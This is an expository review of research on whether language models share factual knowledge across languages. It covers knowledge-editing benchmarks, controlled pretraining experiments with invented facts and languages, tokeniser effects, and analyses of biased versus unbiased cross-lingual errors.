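*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) tests whether edits made in Chinese or English carry over to the other language, using four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most earlier datasets were translated from English, so Hu et al. had DeepSeek-R1 write 1,010 facts first in Chinese and then in English, and people reviewed both versions. One edit changes medieval Europe's main form of economy from the manorial system to industrial manufacturing.

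The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. The score is the percentage of the false answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Method and language of the edits | Chinese questions | English questions | English questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63% | 20% | 19% |
| MEMIT, English | 44% | 75% | 39% |
| MEMIT, both | 63% | 73% | 39% |
| PMET, English | 43% | 20% | 19% |

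MEMIT edits made in one language had almost no effect in the other when judged against a rough baseline. The model scored 44% on Chinese questions after English edits, but a model can get some tokens right without any edit. Hu, Zhou and Xiao don't give scores for the unedited model, so the comparison here is with PMET, another editing method, whose edits barely took hold in Llama 3.

The pattern was similar with only ten edits and when the researchers edited higher layers, so neither the number of edits nor the choice of layers seems to explain it. Even within English, the English edits worked less well on reworded questions, raising the score by only 20 points compared with 56 on the original questions. Chinese edits held up better under rewording but still didn't carry over to English.

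### Nearly orthogonal edits

Hu, Zhou and Xiao also compared the changes to the weights. An edit vector lists every change an edit makes to a layer's table of weights. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their cosine similarity is zero.

Suppose a table has only two weights, and the English edit changes them by (3, 0) while the Chinese edit changes them by (0, 2). The edits are orthogonal, and neither changes the weight that the other depends on. Making both edits together gives their sum, (3, 2). If both languages used the first weight, the Chinese edit might also be (3, 0), and adding the two would give (6, 0), twice the change needed.

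In layer 12 of Llama 3, the cosine similarity between the English and Chinese edits was only 0.027 to 0.042, and editing in both languages at once produced nearly the sum of the two separate edits. The researchers conclude that current models store multilingual knowledge in "disjoint subspaces".

The formula for an edit gives a reason to doubt this. For a single fact, the cosine between two edit vectors is the product of two other cosines:

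cosine of the edits = cosine of the keys × cosine of the value changes

If each of these is 0.2, the cosine of the edits is only 0.04. The value changes are likely to differ even if the model stores the fact once, because one has to make it write English words and the other Chinese characters. The cosine for two wordings of the same edit in English would be a helpful comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

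Another of its measures suggests more overlap. For 1,000 edits, the Jaccard index for the sets of neurons that changed most was just under 0.32. Two sets of equal size with that index share nearly half their members, though the researchers describe the neurons as largely disjoint.

The sums are weak evidence too, because MEMIT largely produces them by design. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, give its formula for many facts at once:

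change in W = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of the edited facts, R holds the value changes, and λC represents the facts to protect. When λC is much larger than K Kᵀ, the changes for separate facts add together. Two unrelated sets of English edits would also combine this way.

Lee's team found that edits in different languages can interfere badly with each other. They edited 700 facts in each of 12 languages and scored the models on the edited questions, rewordings, unrelated questions and questions that follow from the new facts. When they calculated the edits for Llama 3.1 8B separately for each language and added them together, the average score was 0% in every language. Averaging the edits instead gave 46%. Calculating them with a formula that accounts for the keys of all 12 languages gave 66% in English and 55% in Chinese.

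If the edits were independent, adding them should do little harm, and averaging them would leave each at a twelfth of its strength. The results make more sense if the keys overlap, so that the sum changes the same values several times. However, the overlap could come from something common to all edits rather than from these edits stating the same fact in different languages.

### Edits that do spread

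*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LangEdit, a method for making edits in several languages one after another. It restricts each new weight update to directions that should leave earlier edits intact.

They also tested Llama 3 8B in languages they had not used for the edits. The model gave the new answers 56% to 59% of the time, up from 30% to 32% before editing. When they made the edits directly in all six languages, the average was 83%, so about half of the improvement carried over.

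Edits spread far more here than in CLM-Bench, but the test covered only English, German, Dutch, French and Spanish, which all use the Latin alphabet. In the paper's example, an English edit says that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, and the test asks in Spanish where he worked. Both names are spelled the same in English and Spanish. The researchers also edited Chinese facts, but didn't report whether edits spread to or from Chinese.

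Other methods help edits spread by explicitly connecting the languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trains a model on parallel data to carry edits from one language to others. In *BABELEDITS*, Green, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a small change to the hidden states at an entity's name. They then apply the same change wherever one of the entity's names appears, in any of 60 languages. This method spread edits better than the others they tested. The result suggests that a model can often express a new fact in another language once the local name triggers it, and that linking the names is a large part of the problem.

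Green's team also found examples of the mistakes that machine translation can introduce into older tests. Google Translate turned the country Turkey into the German word for the bird, and the soft drink Mountain Dew into "Whisky" in French. If a mistake like this changes the subject of a test question, an edit to the original fact can't spread to it.

### Overriding a fact without replacing it

The test assumes that an edit replaces the stored fact. If the edit only overrides the fact for questions in the language it was made in, the Chinese answer could stay the same even if both languages share one stored copy.

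Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found evidence that ROME and MEMIT work this way. They made thousands of edits in English to GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model and method, they then trained one mask, a fixed pattern that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. The masks zeroed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights.

The masks also worked on 1,700 facts outside their training data. For 68% to 82% of these, the model again preferred the original answer to the false one. A mask can't contain the original answers to questions it was never trained on, so the model must still have held most of them. Because the mask deletes weights instead of restoring their old values, those answers can't have depended much on the deleted weights.

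The team measured what each part of the model contributed to the answer and found that an edit adds a strong signal at the edited layer. Attention in later layers then gives this signal too much weight, so it overrides the original fact. When the team applied the mask while making new edits with ROME, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend heavily on this effect. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) continues the work on restoring a model's original answers.

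Editing a model in English to say that Marie Curie discovered krypton might therefore produce a strong signal for "krypton" when the model processes her English name. If her Chinese name has a different key, it won't trigger that signal, and the model will still answer "radium" in Chinese. This would happen whether the model had one stored copy of the fact or two.

Holmov's team tested only English, so this remains an inference about the multilingual results. It also may not apply to every editing method. Ifergan's team made some edits by fine-tuning, which changes the middle layers more broadly, and the results from their different methods correlated at 0.87. But they fine-tuned on a single sentence per fact, which might also override the old answer without removing it.

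Edits that do spread are more informative, because they show that the changed weights affect answers in both languages. Even then, the languages may share only the pathway through which the edit acts, while the original fact is stored elsewhere. Teaching a model facts it has never seen avoids this problem, because there is no old answer to override. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* does this with ordinary training text.

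## Training models under controlled conditions

To test whether new facts transfer, researchers need to know which languages each fact appeared in during training. Nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini's training data included a Hebrew text that mentions Kreeda Bharti. But researchers who train their own model can make sure a fact appears in only one language. If the model then answers a question about it correctly in another language, it has either transferred the fact or guessed.

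### Facts in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 2 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.2 3B has. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. These models learned only where and when imaginary people were born and died.

The languages were imaginary too, each consisting of sentence patterns made of random words, usually with five patterns for each kind of fact. In one language, "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton" meant that Luke Dunn was born in Edmonton. The two languages shared only years and the names of people and cities.

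Some facts, which the team calls parallel, appeared in both languages. Each remaining fact appeared in only one language, and the team then tested the model on it with an unused pattern from the same language and with the patterns of the other language. The team varied the share of parallel facts from 0% to 30% while keeping the amount of training text the same.

All the models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they had learned them in. Across languages, recall ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. So a model can use two languages almost perfectly and still fail to carry many facts between them, even when every name is spelled the same in both. One model recalled all the years across languages but not all the cities. This may be because the same 100 cities serve as both birthplaces and places of death, whereas the birth years and death years don't overlap.

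To see what distinguished the better models, Blum's team compared the hidden states just before the answer:

unification score = average of (similarity across languages / similarity within a language)

Both similarities are average cosines between sentences that state the same fact. If two sentences in the same language have a similarity of 0.8 and two in different languages have 0.6, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that changing the language alters the hidden state no more than changing the wording does.

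The score correlated with recall across languages at 0.97. The correlation was 0.94 when the team replaced the hidden states with gradients, which describe how each sentence would change the weights in training. These correlations don't prove that similar hidden states cause facts to transfer, because models with more parallel facts had both higher scores and better recall. The score can also mislead on its own, because an untrained model, which hasn't learned to tell the languages apart, scores about 1. The team therefore multiplied the score by recall within a language when choosing between versions of a model.

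The models that transferred facts badly went through an early phase in which their hidden states were grouped by language more than by meaning. Blum's team conclude that facts transfer well only if the model forms a shared representation early in training.

### When the language helps the model guess

Blum's team think that a model separates its languages if it learns to recognise them before it learns the facts. This is most likely when the language helps predict the answer and is easy to recognise.

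Suppose that 80% of the people in Spanish texts were born in Madrid and 20% in Berlin, and that the proportions are reversed in German texts. A model that knows nothing about any individual can use the language of the text to guess the birthplace correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% without it. Training therefore favors learning to identify the language before learning facts about individuals.

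Now suppose the model reads about Ana, who was born in Madrid, only in Spanish, and becomes 90% sure of her birthplace. Those are odds of 9 to 1. As in the example of Popov and Marconi, the language shifts the odds:

odds of Madrid = odds from the language × odds from the name

Spanish already contributes 4 to 1, so Ana's name needs to contribute only 2.25 to 1. In German, the language counts against Madrid.

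| | Birthplaces differ by language | Birthplaces balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of Madrid from Spanish | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds of Madrid from Ana's name | 2.25 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds of Madrid from German | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 |
| Probability of "Madrid" when asked in German | 36% | 90% |

In the unbalanced case, the model answers "Berlin" in German even though it has a single record of Ana. In Blum's models, both the answers and the hidden states for the same fact differed between languages.

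The team tested this explanation by adding the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. In the balanced version, they put each fact in the language where its answer was rarer, until every city and year was equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they put each fact in the language where its answer was already more common. Recall across languages was consistently worst in the imbalanced version, and balancing improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages. This is good evidence that imbalance causes poorer recall across languages, because the two versions contain the same facts and differ only in which language the added facts are written in.

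It also suggests that parallel facts help partly by making the answers in the two languages more alike, which makes the language less useful for guessing an answer. They also show the model that two sentences mean the same thing.

### When the language is easy to recognise

In most of these experiments each word was one token, so a model could identify the language from almost any word. Blum's team also trained models that read one character at a time. When both languages used lower-case letters, a model had to read several characters to identify the language. The team then made the languages easier to tell apart by putting the patterns of one language in capitals.

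The models with only lower-case patterns recalled facts across languages best at every share of parallel facts. The comparison with the models with capitals is more informative, because those models read the same facts, also one character at a time. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training didn't help, and making the model ten times larger or smaller made little difference.

A distinctive script such as Greek also makes a language immediately identifiable, which might be why facts transfer less well between scripts. Blum's team looked for signs of this in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers in a language were more consistent with their English answers when that language shared more tokens with English (average correlation 0.69). But languages that share tokens with English also share the spelling of many answers. When the source language was Japanese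 or Chinese, shared tokens explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

### What a foreign exposure is worth

The same problem appears in models that are thousands of times larger. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text in two languages, mixed with 2,048 invented facts such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". The training text included each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wordings. The models then answered multiple-choice questions.

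The team fitted a straight line to the results. For Arabic questions, it is:

accuracy in Arabic = a + b × (Arabic exposures) + c × (English exposures)

The ratio c / b is the effect of an English exposure relative to an Arabic one. If 1,000 Arabic exposures raise accuracy by 40 points and 1,000 English ones raise it by 2, the ratio is 5%. The table gives the average over both directions.

| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
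|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not tested |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English ones | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, with Russian words mapped to English ones | 23.3% | not tested |

The two copies of English have the same words and grammar, but each token has a different number in each copy, so the input doesn't show the model which tokens match. The slightly negative values are probably noise around zero. The larger model did no better, so a difference in tokens alone was enough to prevent facts from being shared between the copies.

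A model first represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. When Gaber's team made matching tokens share 20% of their embeddings, an exposure in one copy had 8.6% of the effect of an exposure in the other. When they shared 50%, it had 82.7% of the effect.

For Arabic and Russian, the team replaced each word with an English counterpart from a dictionary, keeping the original word order and grammar. This helped considerably, but writing Arabic in Latin letters did not (−0.3%), and shuffling the dictionary removed most of the benefit (3.0%). The shuffled dictionary also makes the languages harder to tell apart by their tokens, so its result is a problem for Blum's explanation and suggests that tokens need to match in meaning too.

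The models may fail partly because they don't link names across languages, rather than because they can't share facts. In the two copies of English, even "Cultramive" has different tokens, so a model trained on text about the company in one copy may not link it to the name in the other. In Blum's training data, names were always the same in both languages, which may be why those models did so much better. Writing Arabic in Latin letters is not a good test of this explanation, because letter-by-letter conversion rarely produces the usual English spelling of a name.

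### English facts in Persian

When a model is tested on real facts, it may answer correctly in the target language because its training data included those facts in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* measures how much apparent transfer arises this way. The researchers further trained a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English so that it would not forget what it had learned.

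The researchers tested 500 facts, each with one right answer and four wrong ones that were hard to rule out. For a person's place of death, for instance, the wrong answers included cities in the region that the person's name suggests. The researchers then trained versions of the model on Persian text, removing different sentences for each version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Persian.

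| Persian training text | All facts | Facts known in English | Facts not known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

The middle column of results is the transfer score. It was 59.7% with the complete Persian text, so most English facts seem to have carried over. It fell to 39.9% when the researchers removed every sentence that named the subject. Removing unrelated text had no such effect, so the model must have learned many of the facts from Persian.

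Even the 39.9% is mostly guessing, since the English model scored 27.5% on the same measure before it had read any Persian. Measured from that baseline, about 60% of the apparent transfer came from the Persian text. If the model guessed correctly 27.5% of the time when a fact did not carry over, only about 17% of its English facts carried over. Allowing for lucky guesses in English too would raise this estimate to about 22%.

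Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer was not enough. In the last column, the model beat the baseline in Persian even on facts it got wrong in English and so could not have transferred. It had probably learned these facts from neighbouring sentences.

Easy wrong options also make transfer look higher than it is. When the researchers drew the options at random from the answers to similar questions, the transfer score rose from 39.9% to 49.9%. For facts about Iranian and other Persian-speaking people and places, it rose from 25.0% to 55.2%. A model can often rule out foreign cities because a person's name sounds Persian, without knowing anything else about that person.

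Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred. For subjects mentioned 100,000 to 10 million times, the score was 46% to 51%. So transfer required frequent mentions in English, but they didn't make it reliable.

These results don't show that the model stored its English and Persian facts separately. Removing every Persian sentence about Einstein also removes his Persian name, so the model may not have recognised him. The researchers put the names back in sentences that gave no relevant facts. This lowered accuracy to 28.0% on the unfinished statements they mainly used, but raised it slightly when they asked direct questions. Such sentences give the model little help in linking a Persian name to the English one, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the facts were stored separately.

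### Frequency and transfer in OLMo

Researchers can also study a larger model without training it themselves if its developer publishes the training text and copies of the model saved during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* does this with OLMo 7B, an open model trained mainly on English. The paper tracks 1,197 facts in 12 languages over 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens.

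OLMo learned most of the facts early in training. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and then hardly changed. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped rising even sooner, at a much lower level, while accuracy in French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving.

To estimate how often OLMo had read each fact, the researchers counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer. At the end of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer across all languages. English may explain some of this correlation, because it is both the most common language in the training text and the one OLMo uses best, but OLMo was also more likely to answer correctly about more frequent facts within individual languages.

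They then looked for transfer by finding, for each language, the document count that best separated OLMo's right answers from its wrong ones. They attribute most of the correct answers below this count to transfer from English. The table excludes facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the languages.

| Language | Cut-off in documents | Correct answers at or above it | Correct answers below it |
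|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 740 | 7 |
| French | 19 | 436 | 134 |
| Chinese | 502 | 17 | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 1 | 209 |

The researchers conclude that OLMo learns facts mainly through frequency and that transfer is limited. The table fits the second claim poorly, since this method would attribute 95% of the correct answers in Chinese and almost all of those in Arabic to transfer. The cut-off is also a weak predictor in these languages. In Chinese it classifies 75% of the facts correctly, but always predicting that OLMo will be wrong would be right for 74%.

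The method probably overestimates transfer. A fact just below the Chinese cut-off could still have appeared in 500 Chinese documents, which might be enough for the model to learn it directly. Many of the surprising successes were also on questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in, so some are likely to be guesses.

The hidden states give better evidence of transfer. For rare facts, OLMo's hidden states in another language were more similar to its English ones when it got the fact right than when it got it wrong. This difference appeared after about 50,000 training steps. But as training went on, the hidden states for the facts it got wrong also became more similar to the English ones, without OLMo learning those facts, so similarity alone wasn't enough.

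The researchers point out that finding causes would require changing the training text, and Gaber's team make the same criticism. The Persian experiment changes that text, and its results support both parts of the OLMo account. The model learned many facts directly from Persian, and the few facts that transferred between languages were mostly about subjects common in English.

### Does translated text help?

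Developers often add translations to a model's training text in the hope that they will help it share facts across languages. Blum's results seem to support this, but in those experiments "parallel" means only that the same fact appears somewhere in both languages, not necessarily in adjacent sentences.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, with pairs of translated sentences making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. By the end of training, the middle layers of all four represented the two languages in a partly shared space, and the proportion of translated pairs made almost no difference to it. The 5% model did best in the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps on a test that made the models continue English stories in Finnish, so the pairs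 may have brought the languages together sooner.

This doesn't contradict Blum, because many of the same facts appear in ordinary English and Finnish web text. The translation dataset also supplied 5% of the training text for all four models, so the model with no pairs was apparently trained on some of those sentences, but not paired with their translations.

Translations in the training text matter more for matching individual words across languages than for answering questions or reasoning. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of similar size on English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that contained both languages, about 2% of the text, cut the models' translation scores by 56%. It worsened answers to questions about a passage in another language by only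 about 10%, and changed reasoning scores by at most 4%. Restoring only the documents that contained translations brought the average translation score back to 91% of its original level.

Neither study asked closed-book questions about facts that had appeared in only one language, so it remains uncertain how translations affect stored facts. If translations mainly teach a model which words correspond, they might help most with names, as with Kreeda Bharti.

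### More sharing without better transfer

In Gaber's experiments, adding a training objective that pulled translated passages together raised the value of an exposure in another language only to 2.5%, although Blum's results with the unification score suggest that making hidden states more alike should improve transfer.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, found a similar mismatch. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, either alone or in pairs with English. The models differed only in their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Each tokeniser had room for about 64,000 tokens, but some divided these between 419 languages and others between as few as two. With fewer languages, each one gets more tokens, so the tokeniser can keep more of its words whole.

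Better tokenisers made the hidden states of translated sentences more alike in the early and middle layers. They also increased the sharing of neurons that help the model recall facts. To measure this, the team switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language and checked how far the right answer's score fell in the other:

sharing = (damage from the other language's neurons − baseline) / (damage from the same language's neurons − baseline)

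The baseline is the damage from switching off neurons that matter for a different fact. If switching off the other language's neurons causes damage of 4, switching off the language's own neurons causes damage of 5, and the baseline is 3, then sharing is (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5. With the tokeniser for 419 languages, sharing with English was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the tokenisers for two languages, it was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic. Chinese showed little systematic improvement.

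This is more direct evidence about shared grounding than similar hidden states are, because the neurons affect the answer. It suggests that the models partly share facts across languages, more so between English and French than between English and Arabic. But it covers only facts that the model got right in both languages, many of which it could have learned from text in both.

Transfer, however, hardly changed. The team measured it by how much adding English improved the prediction of ordinary text in the other language. English helped French, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokeniser the model used. The difference between scripts is therefore unlikely to come only from tokenisers that give non-Latin scripts too few tokens. But predicting ordinary text depends on much more than facts, so facts might have transferred better without visibly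 affecting this measure.

### From small models to frontier models

Experiments with tiny models can show that a cause is sufficient. Blum's models stored facts separately for each language even though the languages had no cultural differences, difficult grammar or unfamiliar names, so none of these is necessary for that to happen. The experiments can't show how often this separation occurs in Gemini or Claude.

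Frontier models learn from far more text, in dozens of languages. Famous facts appear in most of those languages, so the share of what Blum calls parallel facts is very high. A model may also transfer a fact from Hindi to Hebrew through English, which is impossible with only two languages. Model size may matter too. It made little difference in Blum's experiments, but in Gaber's English–Arabic models, going from 360 million to 7 billion parameters raised the value of a foreign exposure from 0.9% to 5.9%.

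Even 5.9% would allow some facts to transfer. At that rate, 1,000 exposures to a fact in English would have the same effect as 59 in Arabic, which may be enough to learn it, while 20 would have the effect of about one, which probably isn't. This fits the Persian results, in which only facts about frequently mentioned subjects transferred, and it could explain why frontier models now fail mainly on obscure facts.

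A single pair of languages can't show which difference between them matters. Persian and English differ in script, grammar and the subjects people write about. Von Rad's team had only two languages that share a script with English and two that don't. The Persian model also learned English first, while developers often mix languages from the start.

It may be hard to tell whether a finished model learned facts separately in each language. Gaber's team argue that training a finished model to give consistent answers can't recover the capacity it used to store the same fact twice. A developer could test for separate learning directly by adding invented facts to a frontier model's training text in one language and asking about them in the others.

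## Separate beliefs or lower confidence

A single wrong answer can't show whether a model has a different belief in another language or just less confidence in the same one. But language models normally pick each answer at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so asking a question many times can show which answer a model gives most often. Piratla and colleagues use this repeated questioning to argue against the fragmented view. They call an error biased if the model's most common answer differs between the two languages, and unbiased if it is the same in both but the answers vary more in the target language.

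The table shows how the two kinds of error might look for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti. The percentages are invented, for a model that gives probability to only ten candidate years.

| Year | Hindi | Hebrew, unbiased | Hebrew, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 (correct) | 90% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1995 | 1.1% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Each of eight other years | 1.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

In the unbiased case, a user who asks once in Hebrew has a 50% chance of getting 1992. If the model answers ten times and we take the most common year, 1992 wins outright about 91% of the time. In the biased case, voting raises the chance of 1995 just as much, and the chance that 1992 wins falls below 1%. Majority voting should therefore close the gap between languages if most errors are unbiased, but not if most are biased.

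"Unbiased" answers can still be wrong. If 1995 were the model's most common answer in Hindi too, voting would make the Hebrew answers agree with the Hindi ones on the wrong year.

### How far confidence can fall

A model gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the odds between those answers. Piratla's team assume that in the unbiased case, the target language multiplies every score by the same factor, γ, which is between 0 and 1:

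probability in target ∝ (probability in source)^γ

If γ is 0.5, the scores are half as large and the odds shrink to their square root. In the Hindi column, the odds of 1992 against any one other year are 81 to 1 (90% to 1.1%). In Hebrew, they fall to 9 to 1. With nine other years, 1992 gets 9/(9 + 9), or 50%.

The team prove that the confidence in the target language can't fall below a certain level. If p is the probability of the favoured answer in the source language and m is the number of possible answers:

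lowest confidence in target = 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − p) / p)^γ)

The lowest value occurs when all the other answers are equally likely, as in the Hindi column. If a single rival year had the remaining 10%, the odds would fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and 1992 would still get 75% in Hebrew. The next table gives the bound for γ = 0.5.

| Confidence in source | Lowest in target, 10 possible answers | Lowest in target, 100 possible answers |
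|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 23% |
| 99% | 77% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 76% |

A model that is slightly uncertain in the source language can therefore be much less certain in the target language. The bound also weakens as the number of possible answers grows. A question that asks for a person's name may have thousands of candidates, so a model could be 99% sure in Hindi and still usually answer wrongly in Hebrew, without holding separate beliefs in the two languages.

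Most users ask only once, so an unbiased error can be as much of a problem for them as a biased one. Given the percentages in the first table, one Hindi answer and one Hebrew answer would agree only 46% of the time, even though the model favours 1992 in both languages.

The bound also assumes that every score is multiplied by the same factor. This is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it keeps all the answers in the same order, including the wrong ones. A model's guesses can depend on the language. Multilingual BERT, for example, tended to answer "Italy" to questions in Italian. A model could therefore rank the same answer first in both languages and still lose more confidence than the bound allows.

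### Estimating the share of biased errors

Piratla's team tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of 2025. The team estimates that the models had no separate belief in the target language for about 90% of ECLeKTic items and 95% of items in a mixed-language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

The mixed-language exam keeps each question in its original language but translates the options into random languages. For example, a model asked in English for the capital of France might have to choose between "Paris", "Berlin", the Korean word for Rome and the Japanese word for Madrid. This is a weak test of whether a model can recall a fact in another language, because the question doesn't change.

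The 95% is also not simply the share of questions on which the favourites match. When they differ, the team count only the change in the probability of the source favourite:

mismatch = |probability in source − probability in target|

Suppose a model gives "Paris" 45% with the original options. With the mixed options, it gives "Paris" 35% and "Rome" 40%. The favourite has changed, but this counts as only a tenth of a mismatch because "Paris" fell by 10 points. If the typical drop were 25 points, an average mismatch of 5% would mean that the favourites differed on 20% of the questions. This method is less affected when two nearly equal answers swap places by chance, which can easily happen in a sample of ten, but it makes separate beliefs look rarer than a direct count would.

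ECLeKTic's answers are free text, so the team used another model to turn each answer into an embedding that represents its meaning. They then used the distance between the source and target answers to decide whether an item counts as biased. For questions about years, they could compare the average years directly.

Distances can be misleading in both directions. The team found that the largest differences between embeddings often reflected the script, so the same answer in Hindi and Hebrew may look like two different answers. Averages can also be close when the model is guessing. If it guessed 1985, 1989, 1998 and 2004 in Hebrew, the average would be 1994, only two years from the correct answer, though it never gave 1992. The 90% estimate may therefore include some questions on which the model had no belief in the target language.

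Some of the apparent bias may come from mistranslated questions. The team checked a few examples that still looked biased after averaging and found translation errors. The Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival called it "Rock Cellar", and the Japanese version of a question about the Sarwadharma inscription asked when it was published instead of when it was issued. The true share of separate beliefs could therefore be lower than 10%. It could also be higher if many guesses were counted as agreement.

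### Testing the prediction

On the ECLeKTic questions about years, accuracy in the target languages rose as the team combined more answers. With the most answers combined, the remaining gap with the source language was not statistically significant for three of four models. This supports the idea that much of the gap comes from scatter in the models' answers. But only about a fifth of ECLeKTic's 384 questions ask for a date, so a gap of several points could easily have gone undetected.

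The team also measured the model's confidence in the source language as the share of its ten answers that matched the most common one. When confidence was higher, the most common answers in the two languages matched more often. At the highest confidence, the gap almost disappeared for both high-resource and low-resource languages. Separate stores of facts for each language could also produce this pattern, since some facts are better known than others in every language, but ECLeKTic's choice of facts makes this explanation less likely.

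Later results from the same group are less clear. If confident answers stay the same when the language changes, accuracy in the target language should rise sharply as accuracy in the source language approaches 100%. But when Bajpai and colleagues compared accuracy in the source and target languages across ECLeKTic questions, a flexible curve fitted no better than a straight line. Ten attempts per question may be too few to show the rise. A model that is 95% confident in its answers will give the same answer in all ten attempts on 60% of questions, yet with ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, its confidence in the target language could be as low as 59%.

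Piratla's team found that setting the temperature to zero introduced bias. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring one. This removes the scatter, but the likeliest first token doesn't always begin the likeliest answer, which may be one reason for the bias. Suppose a model gives 1992 a probability of 40%, 2001 25%, 2005 20% and 2008 15%, and writes years two digits at a time. It will start with "20", which has a total probability of 60%, and then always answer 2001. Voting can't correct this because the same wrong answer appears every time.

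### Adding translations to the question

In another experiment, the team put five translations of the question in the prompt and asked for one answer. They left out the source language and any language written in the same script, so that the model wouldn't see the original question. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic, with the gap between source and target languages in percentage points.

| Model | Target accuracy, original question | Target accuracy, translations added | Gap, original question | Gap, translations added |
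|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.0% | 54.5% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 63.7% | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.3% | 41.5% | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.6% | 62.5% | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 30.9% | 42.9% | 13.4 | 8.5 |

Piratla's team take this as further evidence that the errors are unbiased, since using several versions of a question should average out the noise. But the translations also give the model more ways to recognise a name. An English version of a Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti, for example, could supply the familiar Latin spelling, and Liu's team found that adding English names alone helps.

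The translations didn't always help. For facts from Hebrew asked about in Indonesian, or the reverse, the share that a model got right in both languages fell for four of six models. GPT-5's share fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. These figures come from few questions, but the drop is hard to explain if the translations only average out noise.

### Is the scatter a sign of weak access?

Calling the errors unbiased doesn't explain why answers vary more in another language. Piratla's team say the cause remains unclear. They suggest that models might hedge because training texts in different languages disagree, but they didn't test this.

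Their own results suggest that names cause much of the gap. When they kept the names in the source language's spelling and translated the rest of the question, 60% to 70% of the gap disappeared for Gemini 2.0 models, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Much of the scatter in these models therefore seems to begin when the model reads the name. If so, "scatter" would describe the failure as it appears in the answers, and "weak access" would describe the same failure inside the model.

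The results of Bajpai's team fit this explanation. On ECLeKTic, the 20 models they tested transferred facts much less well between languages with different scripts than between languages that share one. On school mathematics, script made almost no difference, with a HAT score of 89.6 within a script and 89.1 across scripts. A general loss of confidence in languages with a different script should have affected both tasks.

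But how often a name appears in the target language doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although Piratla's team found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across ECLeKTic, the number of languages in which a name appeared on the web poorly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly.

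Models can fail to recall a stored fact even without a change of language. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models simple factual questions with thinking turned on and off, and counted how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct. Thinking helped even when models had 100 attempts, often by more than it did with one. Without thinking, an answer with a 5% probability would almost certainly appear in 100 attempts, so thinking must have brought up answers that were otherwise very unlikely, not just made models choose the right answer more consistently.

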